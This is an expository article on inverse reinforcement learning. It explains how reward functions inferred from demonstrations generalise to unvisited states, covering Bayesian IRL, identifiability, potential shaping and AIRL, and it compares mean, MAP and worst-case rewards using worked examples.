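# Mean, MAP and Worst-Case Rewards in Inverse Reinforcement Learning: How Each Shapes Behaviour Outside the Demonstrations

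## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a goal from behaviour. A program, called the learner, receives demonstrations, which are records of the states an expert passed through and the actions the expert took in them. The learner infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, with higher numbers for those the expert seems to prefer. In most applications, the learner then uses the inferred reward to make a plan and acts on it.

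In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down the reward and a program finds good behaviour by trial and error. The reward is easy to write for chess. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives it as 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. For most tasks it is harder to write. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses the example of a car merging onto a crowded freeway. A designer might reward any action that narrows the difference in speed between the car and the traffic, and penalise any action that widens it. That captures one part of a good merge but leaves out the gap the car should keep in front and behind, and the designer has to tune the reward again for each omission of this kind. By contrast, many recordings of people merging already exist.

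Google Maps engineers have used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million recorded trips. Their reward function had 360 million parameters, and they improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application.

Demonstrations never fully determine the reward, and they constrain it least in states the expert did not visit. A learner acting in such a state must therefore decide how to use the rewards that remain possible. It can act on their average, act on the most probable one, or guard against the worst. These choices often lead to similar behaviour in states the demonstrations cover, but they can lead to completely different behaviour elsewhere. Explaining why requires some notation.

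### States, policies and returns

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution over states, a transition function, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns a probability to each action in every state.

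The return of a policy is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy is expected to collect. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 two steps later. Written as a sum over time,

return = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ].

The same quantity has a second form, and it is the more useful one here. Instead of adding up rewards moment by moment, one can go through the state-action pairs and ask how often the policy visits each. The occupancy u(s, a) is the expected number of visits to the pair, with a visit at time t counting as γᵗ. Every visit to a pair earns the same reward, so the reward comes out of the sum over time:

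return = Σ u(s, a) r(s, a), summed over all pairs (s, a).

The return is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the occupancy and the reward. For example, if a policy visits pair x at times 0 and 2 and pair y at time 1, and then stops, its occupancy with a discount factor of 0.9 is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 at x and 0.9 at y. If the reward is -1 at x and -3 at y, the return is -1.81 - 2.7 = -4.51.

Occupancy depends only on the policy and the environment, and the learner is uncertain only about the reward. For a fixed policy, the return is therefore a linear function of the reward, and if the policy has zero occupancy at a state-action pair, the reward there does not affect its return. Occupancy also determines the policy, because dividing u(s, a) by the total occupancy of state s gives the probability of action a in that state (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020, *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation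 Learning*). Planning thus becomes a linear program that finds, among all occupancies the transition function permits, the one with the largest dot product with the reward.

Real problems have too many states to give each its own reward. The reward is usually defined instead as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a state such as terrain type or distance to the next car. Arora and Doshi describe an early application in which the learner recovered an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features and used them to train a helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. With features, the dot product has one term per feature instead of one per state. Each term is the total amount of a feature that a policy accumulates, discounted as before, multiplied by that feature's weight. These totals are called feature counts.

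### Inferring a reward or copying the actions

Stuart Russell gave inverse reinforcement learning its name in a conference abstract, *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998). He defined the problem as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) traces essentially the same problem to Rudolf Kalman's 1964 work on inverse optimal control. Economists have their own version, which they often use to predict behaviour under conditions outside their data. Rawat and Rust cite a study that estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under the country's very high tax on new cars, then predicted what the same people would do under tax rates that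 Denmark had rarely tried.

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms two years after Russell's abstract. It characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. This set is large, and even includes the reward that is zero everywhere, since under that reward all policies are equally good. Ng and Russell therefore used a heuristic to pick one reward from the set. In the basic version, a linear program maximises the total margin by which the expert's action beats the next-best action, minus a penalty on large rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. The method returns only one reward function, so the user never sees the others that fit equally well.

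The direct alternative to inferring a reward is behavioural cloning, which treats the demonstrations as a table of states and correct actions and trains a program to predict the action from the state. It takes little computation and doesn't assume that the expert is pursuing anything. But its errors compound, as Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) note in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. A small mistake takes the program to a state slightly off the expert's path, where it has fewer examples to go on, so another mistake becomes more likely.

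A cloned policy can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose an expert walks close to a ledge because the floor is dry. On a wet floor the same steps may end in a fall, and the copied actions don't show how to correct them. A learner that has inferred that falling is very bad and extra steps are slightly bad can plan again with the new transition probabilities and keep further from the edge. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the argument that even a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless, while the reward still applies. They add that if new states appear, the reward probably "simply needs to be extended" to them. "Simply" is optimistic, because the ledge example works only when the expert's behaviour already gave evidence about falling. If the new states contain something the behaviour gave no evidence about, planning will still produce a policy, but part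 of the reward behind it will be a guess.

### A probability for every reward

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) infer a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their first example is an MDP with four states, in which the expert repeatedly chooses an action that leads at random to one of three states. A high reward in any of the three would explain the choice, so reporting only one explanation would discard what the learner knows about the other two.

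The distribution starts as a prior, which gives the plausibility of each reward function before any demonstration. When nothing else is known, Ramachandran and Amir suggest giving equal probability to every reward between fixed limits. When most states probably have negligible reward, they prefer a bell-shaped or sharply peaked prior centred on zero. For planning tasks with a few valuable goal states, they propose a prior that concentrates probability at the two extremes of the reward range. The prior can also include domain knowledge. For simulated adventure games, they used one that links the rewards of neighbouring states, and the inferred reward was closer to the true reward than with the uninformed priors.

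Next comes a model of how rewards produce behaviour. It needs the Q-value of an action, written Q(s, a): the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. An expert is Boltzmann-rational if better actions are exponentially more probable,

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)), with the sum over all actions b available in s.

The parameter β sets how reliably the expert chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as β grows the best action becomes all but certain. If one of two actions is better by 1, the expert takes it with probability 0.73 at β = 1 and with probability 0.993 at β = 5. Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the expert is trying to maximise reward, not exploring, and that the expert's policy stays the same over time. The choices are then independent given the reward, and the likelihood of a whole set of demonstrations D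 is the product of the probabilities of the single choices. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior:

P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D).

Suppose an expert at a fork can go straight, which takes 3 steps and crosses one cell of gravel, or take a detour of 5 steps on clear floor. Each step has a reward of -1. The learner starts with equal probability on two hypotheses: gravel adds no penalty, or it adds a penalty of 4. Under the first, the direct route has return -3 and the detour -5, so an expert with β = 1 takes the detour with probability 0.12. Under the second, the direct route has return -7, and the probability of the detour is 0.88. Observing one detour therefore raises the probability that gravel is penalised from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second detour raises it to 0.98. If the learner had assumed a noisier expert, with β = 0.1, the first detour would have raised it only to 0.55. The strength of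 the evidence depends on β, which the learner usually has to assume.

In the original formula, Ramachandran and Amir write the likelihood as an exponential of Q divided by a normalising constant, which they then absorb into the posterior's normalising constant. But the denominator above changes with the reward, and more recent papers, including those of Brown, Coleman and colleagues and Bajgar and colleagues, write it out. The likelihood then depends only on the differences between Q-values in the same state. Leaving the denominator out lets a reward that raises the value of every action equally gain probability, even though it gives the demonstrator no more reason to choose the demonstrated actions. Notation also varies between papers, as Ramachandran and Amir call the parameter α, and Arora and Doshi divide by β where the formula above multiplies by it.

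The posterior is hard to compute because P(D) is an integral over all possible reward functions, and with a hundred states that integral has a hundred dimensions. Ramachandran and Amir avoid the integral with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits each region of the space in proportion to its probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, starts at a random point on a grid of reward functions and at each step proposes a neighbouring one. If the neighbour is more probable under the posterior, the walk moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the neighbour's posterior probability divided by that of the current reward function. P(D) cancels in this ratio, so it never has to be computed. After a long run, the visited reward functions serve as a sample of the posterior, and later calculations can treat it as a list of N rewards with probability 1/N each.

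Every proposed reward requires new Q-values, and finding them means solving the planning problem for that reward. PolicyWalk reduces this work by keeping the current optimal policy and updating it only when the new reward makes another action better, but it is still too slow for large problems. Brown, Coleman and colleagues point out that in tasks with visual input, solving the planning problem once can take hours or days of training, so a sampler that must solve it many times is infeasible. Their own method replaces the likelihood with one based on rankings of whole demonstrations. It requires no planning during inference and draws 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop. Bajgar and colleagues keep the Boltzmann model but fit an approximate distribution over Q-values and derive the rewards from it. Deriving rewards this way requires no planning, because the reward of an action is its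 Q-value minus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Theirs is the first Bayesian method of this kind to learn from raw pixels. They observe that most work applying inverse reinforcement learning to real traffic and real robots still produces a single reward function with no measure of uncertainty.

Ramachandran and Amir tested Bayesian reward estimation on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, using demonstrations from two imperfect agents, one that had stopped learning early and one that looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Their estimate came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and it led to better policies. This is good evidence that keeping the whole distribution over rewards helps when the expert is fallible, but it doesn't show how the learned reward performs in unfamiliar situations. The paper lists as an open question how well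 a learned reward would work if the learner's transition function differed from the expert's.

### Three routes to a goal

To act, the learner has to turn a posterior over many possible rewards into one policy, and there are three standard ways to do it. The first is to plan with the mean reward, which is the average of the candidate rewards weighted by posterior probability. The second is to plan with the MAP (maximum a posteriori) reward, the candidate with the highest posterior probability or density. The third is to find the lowest return each policy could get under any candidate reward and choose the policy for which it is highest, called the worst-case policy.

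Brown, Niekum and Petrik give two situations in which the choice of reward matters. An autonomous car detects an object of an unknown kind on the road ahead, and a robot vacuum reaches a floor pattern it has never seen. Both lack a reward for what they have encountered because it was absent from their demonstrations. The car should slow down or change lanes, whereas a wrong guess by the vacuum would do little harm.

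In an invented example, a robot has three routes to a goal. Each step gives a reward of -1. Some cells have a terrain that never appears in the demonstrations, and each of these adds an unknown reward w. Route A takes 3 steps and crosses 2 unfamiliar cells, route B takes 5 steps and crosses 1, and route C takes 8 steps and crosses none. Rewards are not discounted, but returns stay finite because every route ends at the goal. A route's return is the dot product of its feature counts (steps and unfamiliar cells) and the weights (-1 and w), which gives -3 + 2w for route A, -5 + w for route B and -8 for route C.

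The posterior allows three values of w. With probability 0.6 the terrain is harmless and w = 0. With probability 0.3 it is a nuisance, such as soft ground that strains the motor, and w = -2. With probability 0.1 it does real damage and w = -20.

| Route | Return if w = 0 (probability 0.6) | Return if w = -2 (probability 0.3) | Return if w = -20 (probability 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3 steps, 2 unfamiliar cells | -3 | -7 | -43 |
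| B: 5 steps, 1 unfamiliar cell | -5 | -7 | -25 |
| C: 8 steps, no unfamiliar cells | -8 | -8 | -8 |

The best route depends on w. Route A has the highest return if the terrain is harmless and ties with route B if it is a nuisance, but it does much worse in the last column. Route C has the same return in every column because it never enters the unfamiliar terrain. The robot has only a posterior over w, under which the MAP reward selects route A, the mean reward selects route B, and the worst-case reward selects route C.

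## What demonstrations reveal about unvisited states

The example of the three routes assigned probabilities to w, the reward of a terrain the expert never crossed. A real learner has to estimate those probabilities. Demonstrations can contain some evidence about a state the expert never entered, but that evidence is one-sided, and the rest has to come from assumptions about how rewards in different states are related.

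### The feasible set

The feasible set contains every reward function consistent with the demonstrated behaviour under a stated model of the expert. Suppose the model is that the expert always acts optimally. A reward function then belongs to the set if, in every state s that the expert visits, the demonstrated action a satisfies

Q(s, a) ≥ Q(s, b) for every available action b.

If the expert is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows the exact action probabilities, the inequalities become equations, because the ratio of two probabilities fixes the difference between the two Q-values:

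Q(s, a) - Q(s, b) = (1/β) log( P(a | s) / P(b | s) ).

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations for both models and for a third, the entropy-regularised expert, which maximises return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Much of the theory uses this third model because its optimal policy is unique. Under all three models, the conditions for fitting the demonstrations apply only in states the expert reaches, and the set is unbounded, so some rewards can grow without limit and still fit.

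Unlimited demonstrations don't reduce the set to a single reward. Any constant reward still fits an optimal expert, as the all-zero reward did in Ng and Russell's analysis. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this familiar example doesn't carry over to the entropy-regularised expert, who would respond to a constant reward by acting at random. Adding a constant to a reward that already fits is harmless under all three models, as long as every trajectory has the same length. (If some routes end sooner than others, a constant per step favours the long ones or the short ones.)

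The scale of the reward is also uncertain. Multiplying every reward by 2 leaves an optimal expert's behaviour unchanged. It would make a Boltzmann-rational expert choose the best actions more often, but the learner can infer the scale from this only if it knows β, because doubling the reward and halving β leaves the action probabilities the same.

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999, is less obvious and causes more trouble. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and replace the reward r with

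r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) - Φ(s₀), the second adds γ²Φ(s₂) - γΦ(s₁), and so on, until only -Φ(s₀) is left. Every path from the same starting state gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. All Q-values in state s fall by Φ(s), so the differences between them stay the same, and so does the Boltzmann likelihood.

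*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that an optimal expert's trajectories leave the rewards in unvisited states almost unconstrained. The only restriction is that leaving the visited states must not become optimal. For example, a reward of 1,000 in an unvisited room is consistent with the demonstrations as long as stepping through the door carries a large enough penalty to cancel it.

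A Boltzmann-rational expert takes every action with some probability, so with infinite data it visits every state it can reach, and only the rewards of unreachable states remain unconstrained. Visiting all the reachable states can take a very large amount of data, however. With β = 5, an expert choosing between two actions whose values differ by 4 picks the worse one about once in 485 million choices.

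### Two rewards that agree until the environment changes

Shaping is harmless if the learner plans in the environment where the expert acted, because all the shaped rewards have the same optimal policy there, but their optimal policies may differ in another environment.

A room has two buttons, x and y. Button x opens the left room, button y opens the right room, and the task ends one step later. The expert's true reward is 10 for being in the left room and 0 for everything else. Shaping this reward with a potential of 10 on the left room and 0 elsewhere, without discounting, moves the reward from the room to the button, so pressing x is worth 10 and being in the left room is worth 0.

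| Environment and reward | Return from pressing x | Return from pressing y |
|---|---|---|
| Original wiring, reward in the left room | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Original wiring, reward on button x | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Swapped wiring, reward in the left room | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
| Swapped wiring, reward on button x | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

With the original wiring, the two rewards give identical returns, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. If an electrician then swaps the wires, a learner with the reward on the button will press x, enter the wrong room, and get nothing the expert valued. It will do this even if it knows about the new wiring, because its reward is for pressing the button.

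Demonstrations constrain rewards even less when those rewards depend on the next state. Suppose an action leads to ice or dry floor with equal probability. Rewards of -2 for both outcomes have the same average as 6 for ice and -10 for dry floor, and the expert's choice depends only on the average. If ice becomes nine times as likely as dry floor, the first average stays at -2 but the second rises to 4.4. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the transition probabilities for a state and action change, a reward can fit the original behaviour perfectly and have any expected value for that state and action in the new environment. Their result requires the reward to depend on the next state, which many reward-learning methods allow.

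### What it takes to identify the reward

The size of the remaining freedom is known exactly in some cases. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an entropy-regularised expert whose policy the learner knows perfectly. They show that one can pick any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy and have v as its value function:

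r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) - γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′), summed over next states s′.

Here π is the expert's policy, P gives the transition probabilities and λ is the weight of the randomness bonus. The terms in v are potential shaping again. We can get the same answer by counting. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 300 independent numbers because the action probabilities in each state sum to 1. This leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

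A second environment can remove this ambiguity. In the button example, if the expert is reliable, one demonstration with the swapped wiring would show which reward the expert has. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two experts with the same reward, acting under different transition probabilities or discount factors, generally determines the reward up to an added constant. The two environments must differ enough that no non-constant change to one expert's value function can be offset by a change to the other's. Even then, rewards in states that neither expert can reach remain unidentified.

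Kim and colleagues found that a single environment can suffice if the task has a fixed length and deterministic transitions. With a fixed end point, the shaping terms no longer cancel completely, and the leftover term for the final state changes which trajectories the expert prefers. The remaining obstacle is periodicity. If red and blue states strictly alternate, adding c to every red state and subtracting c/γ from every blue one can leave all choices unchanged. One state where the expert can wait breaks the alternation. For environments in which every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, Kim and colleagues prove that aperiodicity is necessary and, with a long enough task, sufficient. They therefore advise neuroscientists who use a mouse's path through a maze to infer what it wants to let the mouse stay in place.

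These theorems assume that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much depends on that assumption with a two-state example, where one state has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The expert's actions have no effect on the next state in the first training environment and a very small effect in the second. In principle, the two environments differ enough to identify the reward, but the expert behaves almost randomly in both, so the negative of the true reward fits its behaviour nearly as well as the true reward does. In a new environment where the expert could stay in the good state forever, an ordinary planner using the negated reward leaves that state at every opportunity and spends only half its time there.

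Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much two environments differ, based on the angles between their sets of shaping transformations. With enough data from two sufficiently different environments, they can guarantee good performance under any transition probabilities, whereas a single environment lets them guarantee it only for small changes to those probabilities.

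If the researcher controls the environments, it makes sense to choose ones that reveal more about the reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a reward that is linear in known features and measures how strongly the optimal policy in each environment responds to each possible change in the reward. Shaping and rewards in unreachable states produce no response, so no amount of data from that environment can reveal them. The algorithm first collects demonstrations from every available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate, it repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most information about the parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations revealed least. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the baselines to learn an equally transferable reward,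 but it only helps with parts of the reward that affect behaviour in at least one available environment.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

The learner can restrict the rewards it considers instead of collecting demonstrations in a second environment. The misleading reward in the button example gave different values to pressing x and pressing y in the same state. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot do this, so the learner has to correctly attribute the difference of 10 to the two rooms.

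Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm around this restriction, usually called AIRL. It alternates between training a classifier and training a policy. The classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. What makes the reward recoverable is the form of the classifier. It outputs the probability that a transition came from the expert as

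exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s′) - h(s).

The terms in h have the form of potential shaping, so h can absorb the shaping and leave the reward in g. After training, the user keeps g, discards h, and trains a new policy in the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. They also prove that a reward that gives the right policy under all possible transition probabilities must depend only on the state.

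In the first experiment, on random MDPs with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward. When the learned reward g could also depend on the action, the algorithm found a shaped reward, and policies trained on it did only slightly better than random behaviour after the transition probabilities changed. In a maze whose wall moved between training and testing, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The other methods led the agent along the old path, which the wall now blocked.

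The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues trained the reward on a healthy robot, then shrank and disabled its two front legs. A policy trained on the state-only reward turned the robot to face forwards and crawled with the hind legs, scoring 130.3 on average over five runs. The policy copied from the healthy robot scored -58.8 and did not move forward. The learned reward therefore transferred well enough to produce a new gait, but its policy scored less than half the 315.5 achieved by training on the true reward.

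Restricting the reward to states hurts performance when the expert cares about actions, for example because they use energy. On an imitation task with a running robot and no change of environment, the state-only version scored 891.9 and the unrestricted version 1,839.8.

The proof also requires that all states be linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues found this condition imprecise about the role of actions. In an environment with only one action, all states can be linked, yet watching the expert gives no information because the expert has no choice to make. They repaired the theorem by also requiring either deterministic transitions or enough independent actions to steer among the possible next states.

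Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a three-state counterexample in which all the states are linked but AIRL can't separate the reward from the transitions. The middle state leads to each of the three states with equal probability, and the expert never leaves either outer state after entering it. Zhang and colleagues instead propose a condition on the rank of the transition matrix under the expert's policy. They admit that this condition can't be tested when the transitions are unknown, but they expect it to hold in most practical settings.

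Zhang and colleagues also examined why several later papers had reported poor transfer from AIRL. Some of those papers had switched to a newer policy-training algorithm, soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove that this bonus makes the learned reward depend partly on the original transition probabilities. They recommend learning the reward with a standard algorithm and using soft actor-critic only afterwards, in the new environment. AIRL's rewards therefore transfer only under fairly narrow conditions, and its success depends partly on the choice of policy-training algorithm, even though these algorithms look interchangeable.

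Even when all the conditions hold, AIRL handles changed transitions but not terrain absent from the training environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the two environments have very different reachable states, the learned reward in the new one depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases.

### What avoiding a state reveals

An expert who pays a price to stay out of a state does provide evidence about it. Suppose a detour has a return of -6, and a shortcut through an unfamiliar cell has a return of -4 + w, where w is the reward of that cell. The shortcut is better by 2 + w, so a Boltzmann-rational expert takes the detour with probability

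P(detour | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(2 + w))).

The table gives this probability for β = 1, and the probability that the expert takes the detour ten times out of ten.

| w | One detour | Ten detours in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.018 | less than 10⁻¹⁷ |
| 0 | 0.119 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| -2 | 0.500 | 0.001 |
| -4 | 0.881 | 0.281 |
| -6 | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| -10 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |
| -20 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last column, read as a likelihood for w, practically excludes values of 0 and above and makes -2 very unlikely, but it is almost flat below about -6. An expert who thinks the cell is worth -10 already avoids it nearly every time, so one who thinks it is worth -20 can't avoid it much more often. It would take more than 2,000 consecutive detours to double the odds of -20 relative to -10. Avoidance therefore sets an upper bound on the reward but no lower bound.

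A more reliable expert makes the upper bound on w sharper but does not constrain w from below. As β grows, the likelihood approaches a step function that is 1 for w below -2 and 0 for w above it, which is the inequality from the feasible set.

The learner could get a lower bound only by seeing the expert use the shortcut at least sometimes. If the expert crossed the cell once in ten trips, the most likely value of w would be -4.2, but the cell would then be a visited state. The missing bound is hard to avoid because it matters most for states so bad that a competent expert never enters them.

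The upper bound also depends on how much reward the expert would have lost by making the detour. If visiting a cell would have taken 20 extra steps at -1 each, staying away only shows that w is probably below about 20. Experts avoid most of the world because it isn't on their way, and this avoidance is very weak evidence of danger.

### Shared features and similar states

So far each state has had its own reward. If the rewards instead come from shared feature weights or some other shared formula, evidence about one state is also evidence about others. How the reward extends to unvisited states depends on the formula.

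With a linear reward, the learner can evaluate a new combination of familiar features by adding their weights. If the demonstrations have fixed the weights of gravel and steep slopes, the learner gives a steep gravel slope the sum of the two, even if gravel is tolerable on flat ground but treacherous on a hill. If gravel and slopes always occur together in the training environment, the demonstrations constrain only the sum of the weights, and the learner has to guess the reward of flat gravel.

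Demonstrations give no information about the reward for a feature that never occurs in them. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, describe a ground robot trained among grass, dirt and road, then sent into an area that also has water. The training data contain no water, so a maximum-likelihood method leaves the weight for water at its initial value, and the robot drives into the water. A lower initial value might have prevented this, but it would have been just as arbitrary.

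A linear reward has the same slope at every value of a numerical feature, including values outside the demonstrations. Suppose a learner estimates from driving at moderate speeds that the weight on speed is -0.02 per km/h, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Speed then contributes -1 at 50 km/h, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and -4 at 200 km/h, with a standard deviation of 2. The uncertainty grows with speed, as it should, but it covers only errors in the slope, not the possibility that the true penalty rises much more steeply above 100 km/h.

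A Gaussian process assumes that states with similar features have similar rewards, rather than that reward is linear in the features. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated. With the common radial-basis kernel, the correlation is exp(-d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the states' features and ℓ is a length scale. As a simplified example, suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, ℓ = 1, and one state's reward is known to be exactly -4. For a state at distance 1, the estimated reward is -2.4 with a standard deviation of 1.6. At distance 3, the estimate is -0.04 and the standard deviation is back to 2.0. The estimate therefore returns to the prior for states whose distance from the demonstrations is large relative to ℓ.

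A neural network has no such default. If it uses rectified linear units, which output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, then it eventually becomes linear along any straight line away from the data, with a slope that the designer didn't choose. With some other units, the output levels off instead. An ordinary network also gives a single number for the reward, with no measure of uncertainty. Bajgar and colleagues add uncertainty by having the network output a mean and a standard deviation for each Q-value, along with a position in an internal feature space. They then compute the correlations between Q-values by applying a radial-basis kernel to these positions. But training compares the result with the prior only in the states it receives, so the network's outputs can depart from the prior elsewhere. They therefore recommend training on additional states that don't come from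 the expert.

| Representation | Estimate far from the demonstrations | Uncertainty there |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward for each state | The prior, apart from evidence of avoidance | The prior's, apart from evidence of avoidance |
| Linear in features | Same slope as near the data; the prior for features that never occurred | Grows with the feature's value |
| Gaussian process, radial-basis kernel | Returns to the prior mean | Returns to the prior's |
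| Neural network | Depends on architecture, initial weights and training | None, unless a further method supplies it |

None of these is right in general. Each relies on an assumption about the world, such as that rewards add up or that nearby states are alike, and the demonstrations can't test that assumption in states they don't cover. If the assumption is false, the learner's posterior in those states may be narrow and wrong.

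### Where only the prior is left

Suppose that the expert paid nothing to avoid a state and that it shares no informative features with visited ones. The likelihood is then the same for every value of w, and it cancels from Bayes' theorem:

P(w | D) / P(w′ | D) = P(w) / P(w′).

The posterior is the prior. The same holds for part of the range when the likelihood is flat only there, as with very low values of w in the detour example. (A kernel is strictly speaking part of the prior too, since it encodes which states the learner considers similar before it sees any data. What is left here is the prior's opinion about w itself.)

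Declaring all rewards equally plausible doesn't avoid this. The feasible set is unbounded, so a uniform prior over all of it isn't a probability distribution. The user has to set limits, and Lazzati and Metelli show that even a uniform prior within limits favours some policies over others.

The effect can be large. With the prior from the three-routes example (0.6 for w = 0, 0.3 for w = -2 and 0.1 for w = -20), ten detours at β = 1 raise the probability of -20 to 0.997. The expert's behaviour fits a value of -8 nearly as well, but the learner is almost certain that the cell is catastrophic because the prior didn't include -8. If the prior had split the 0.1 equally between -8 and -20, the same ten detours would have left them with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.50.

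## The mean reward

Acting on the mean reward is the simplest use of a posterior. If the aim is the highest expected return, replacing the whole distribution with its mean loses nothing.

### Why one average reward is enough

Take a policy with occupancy u, and write r̄(s, a) for the mean reward. The policy's expected return over the posterior is

E[ Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) ] = Σ u(s, a) E[ r(s, a) ] = Σ u(s, a) r̄(s, a).

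The expectation can move inside the sum because the occupancy doesn't depend on the reward. The last expression is the return of the same policy under the mean reward r̄. Since this holds for every policy, the policy with the highest expected return is also optimal for r̄.

That policy also minimises expected regret. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of a comparison policy's return under the same reward, and the comparison here is the optimal policy for that reward. If V*(r) is the optimal policy's return under r, the expected regret is

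E[ V*(r) - Σ u(s, a) r(s, a) ] = E[ V*(r) ] - Σ u(s, a) r̄(s, a).

The first term on the right is the same whatever the learner does, so the learner can reduce its expected regret only by raising its return under r̄. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for a learner in a new environment with a limit on some cost, following an earlier theorem by Ramachandran and Amir. The same argument applies with the cost limit because the limit only removes some policies from the comparison.

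Averaging reduces a sample of thousands of rewards to one, which any standard planner can use. If the rewards are neural networks, the learner has to average their outputs, not their weights. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) used the mean this way in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. They asked people to write a separate reward for each of several training environments, treated these rewards as evidence about one true reward, and planned with the posterior mean. Across a grid world and a robot-arm task, this took people 51.4% less time than tuning a single reward for all the environments, and regret in new environments was 69.8% lower. These results show that the mean can work well, but the study didn't compare it with other ways of using the same posterior.

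### The three routes again

In the example of the three routes, the unfamiliar terrain has a mean reward of

0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × (-2) + 0.1 × (-20) = -2.6.

The table gives each route's return with w = -2.6, and its regret against the best route for each possible w.

| Route | Return at mean w | Regret if w = 0 | Regret if w = -2 | Regret if w = -20 | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -8.2 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 3.5 |
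| B | -7.6 | 2 | 0 | 17 | 2.9 |
| C | -8.0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 3.3 |

Route B does best on both measures, but it isn't the sole best route at any of the three values of w. It ties with route A at w = -2, and another route beats it at the other two values. The posterior gives w = -2.6 probability zero. The mean reward can therefore lead to a compromise that isn't the sole best choice under any candidate reward.

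The compromise is also sensitive to small changes in the probabilities. Route B is best only when the mean of w is between -3 and -2. If the probability of -20 were 0.13 instead of 0.10, with the rest still split two to one between 0 and -2, the robot would take route C. If the probability were 0.06, it would take route A. Rare disasters do affect the mean, but only in proportion to their probability.

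### Equal means and unequal risks

Suppose one robot's posterior puts all its probability on w = -2.6, and another's puts 0.99 on w = 0 and 0.01 on w = -260. Both posteriors have the same mean, so both robots take route B. The first robot gets a return of -7.6, while the second gets -5 in 99% of cases and -265 in 1%.

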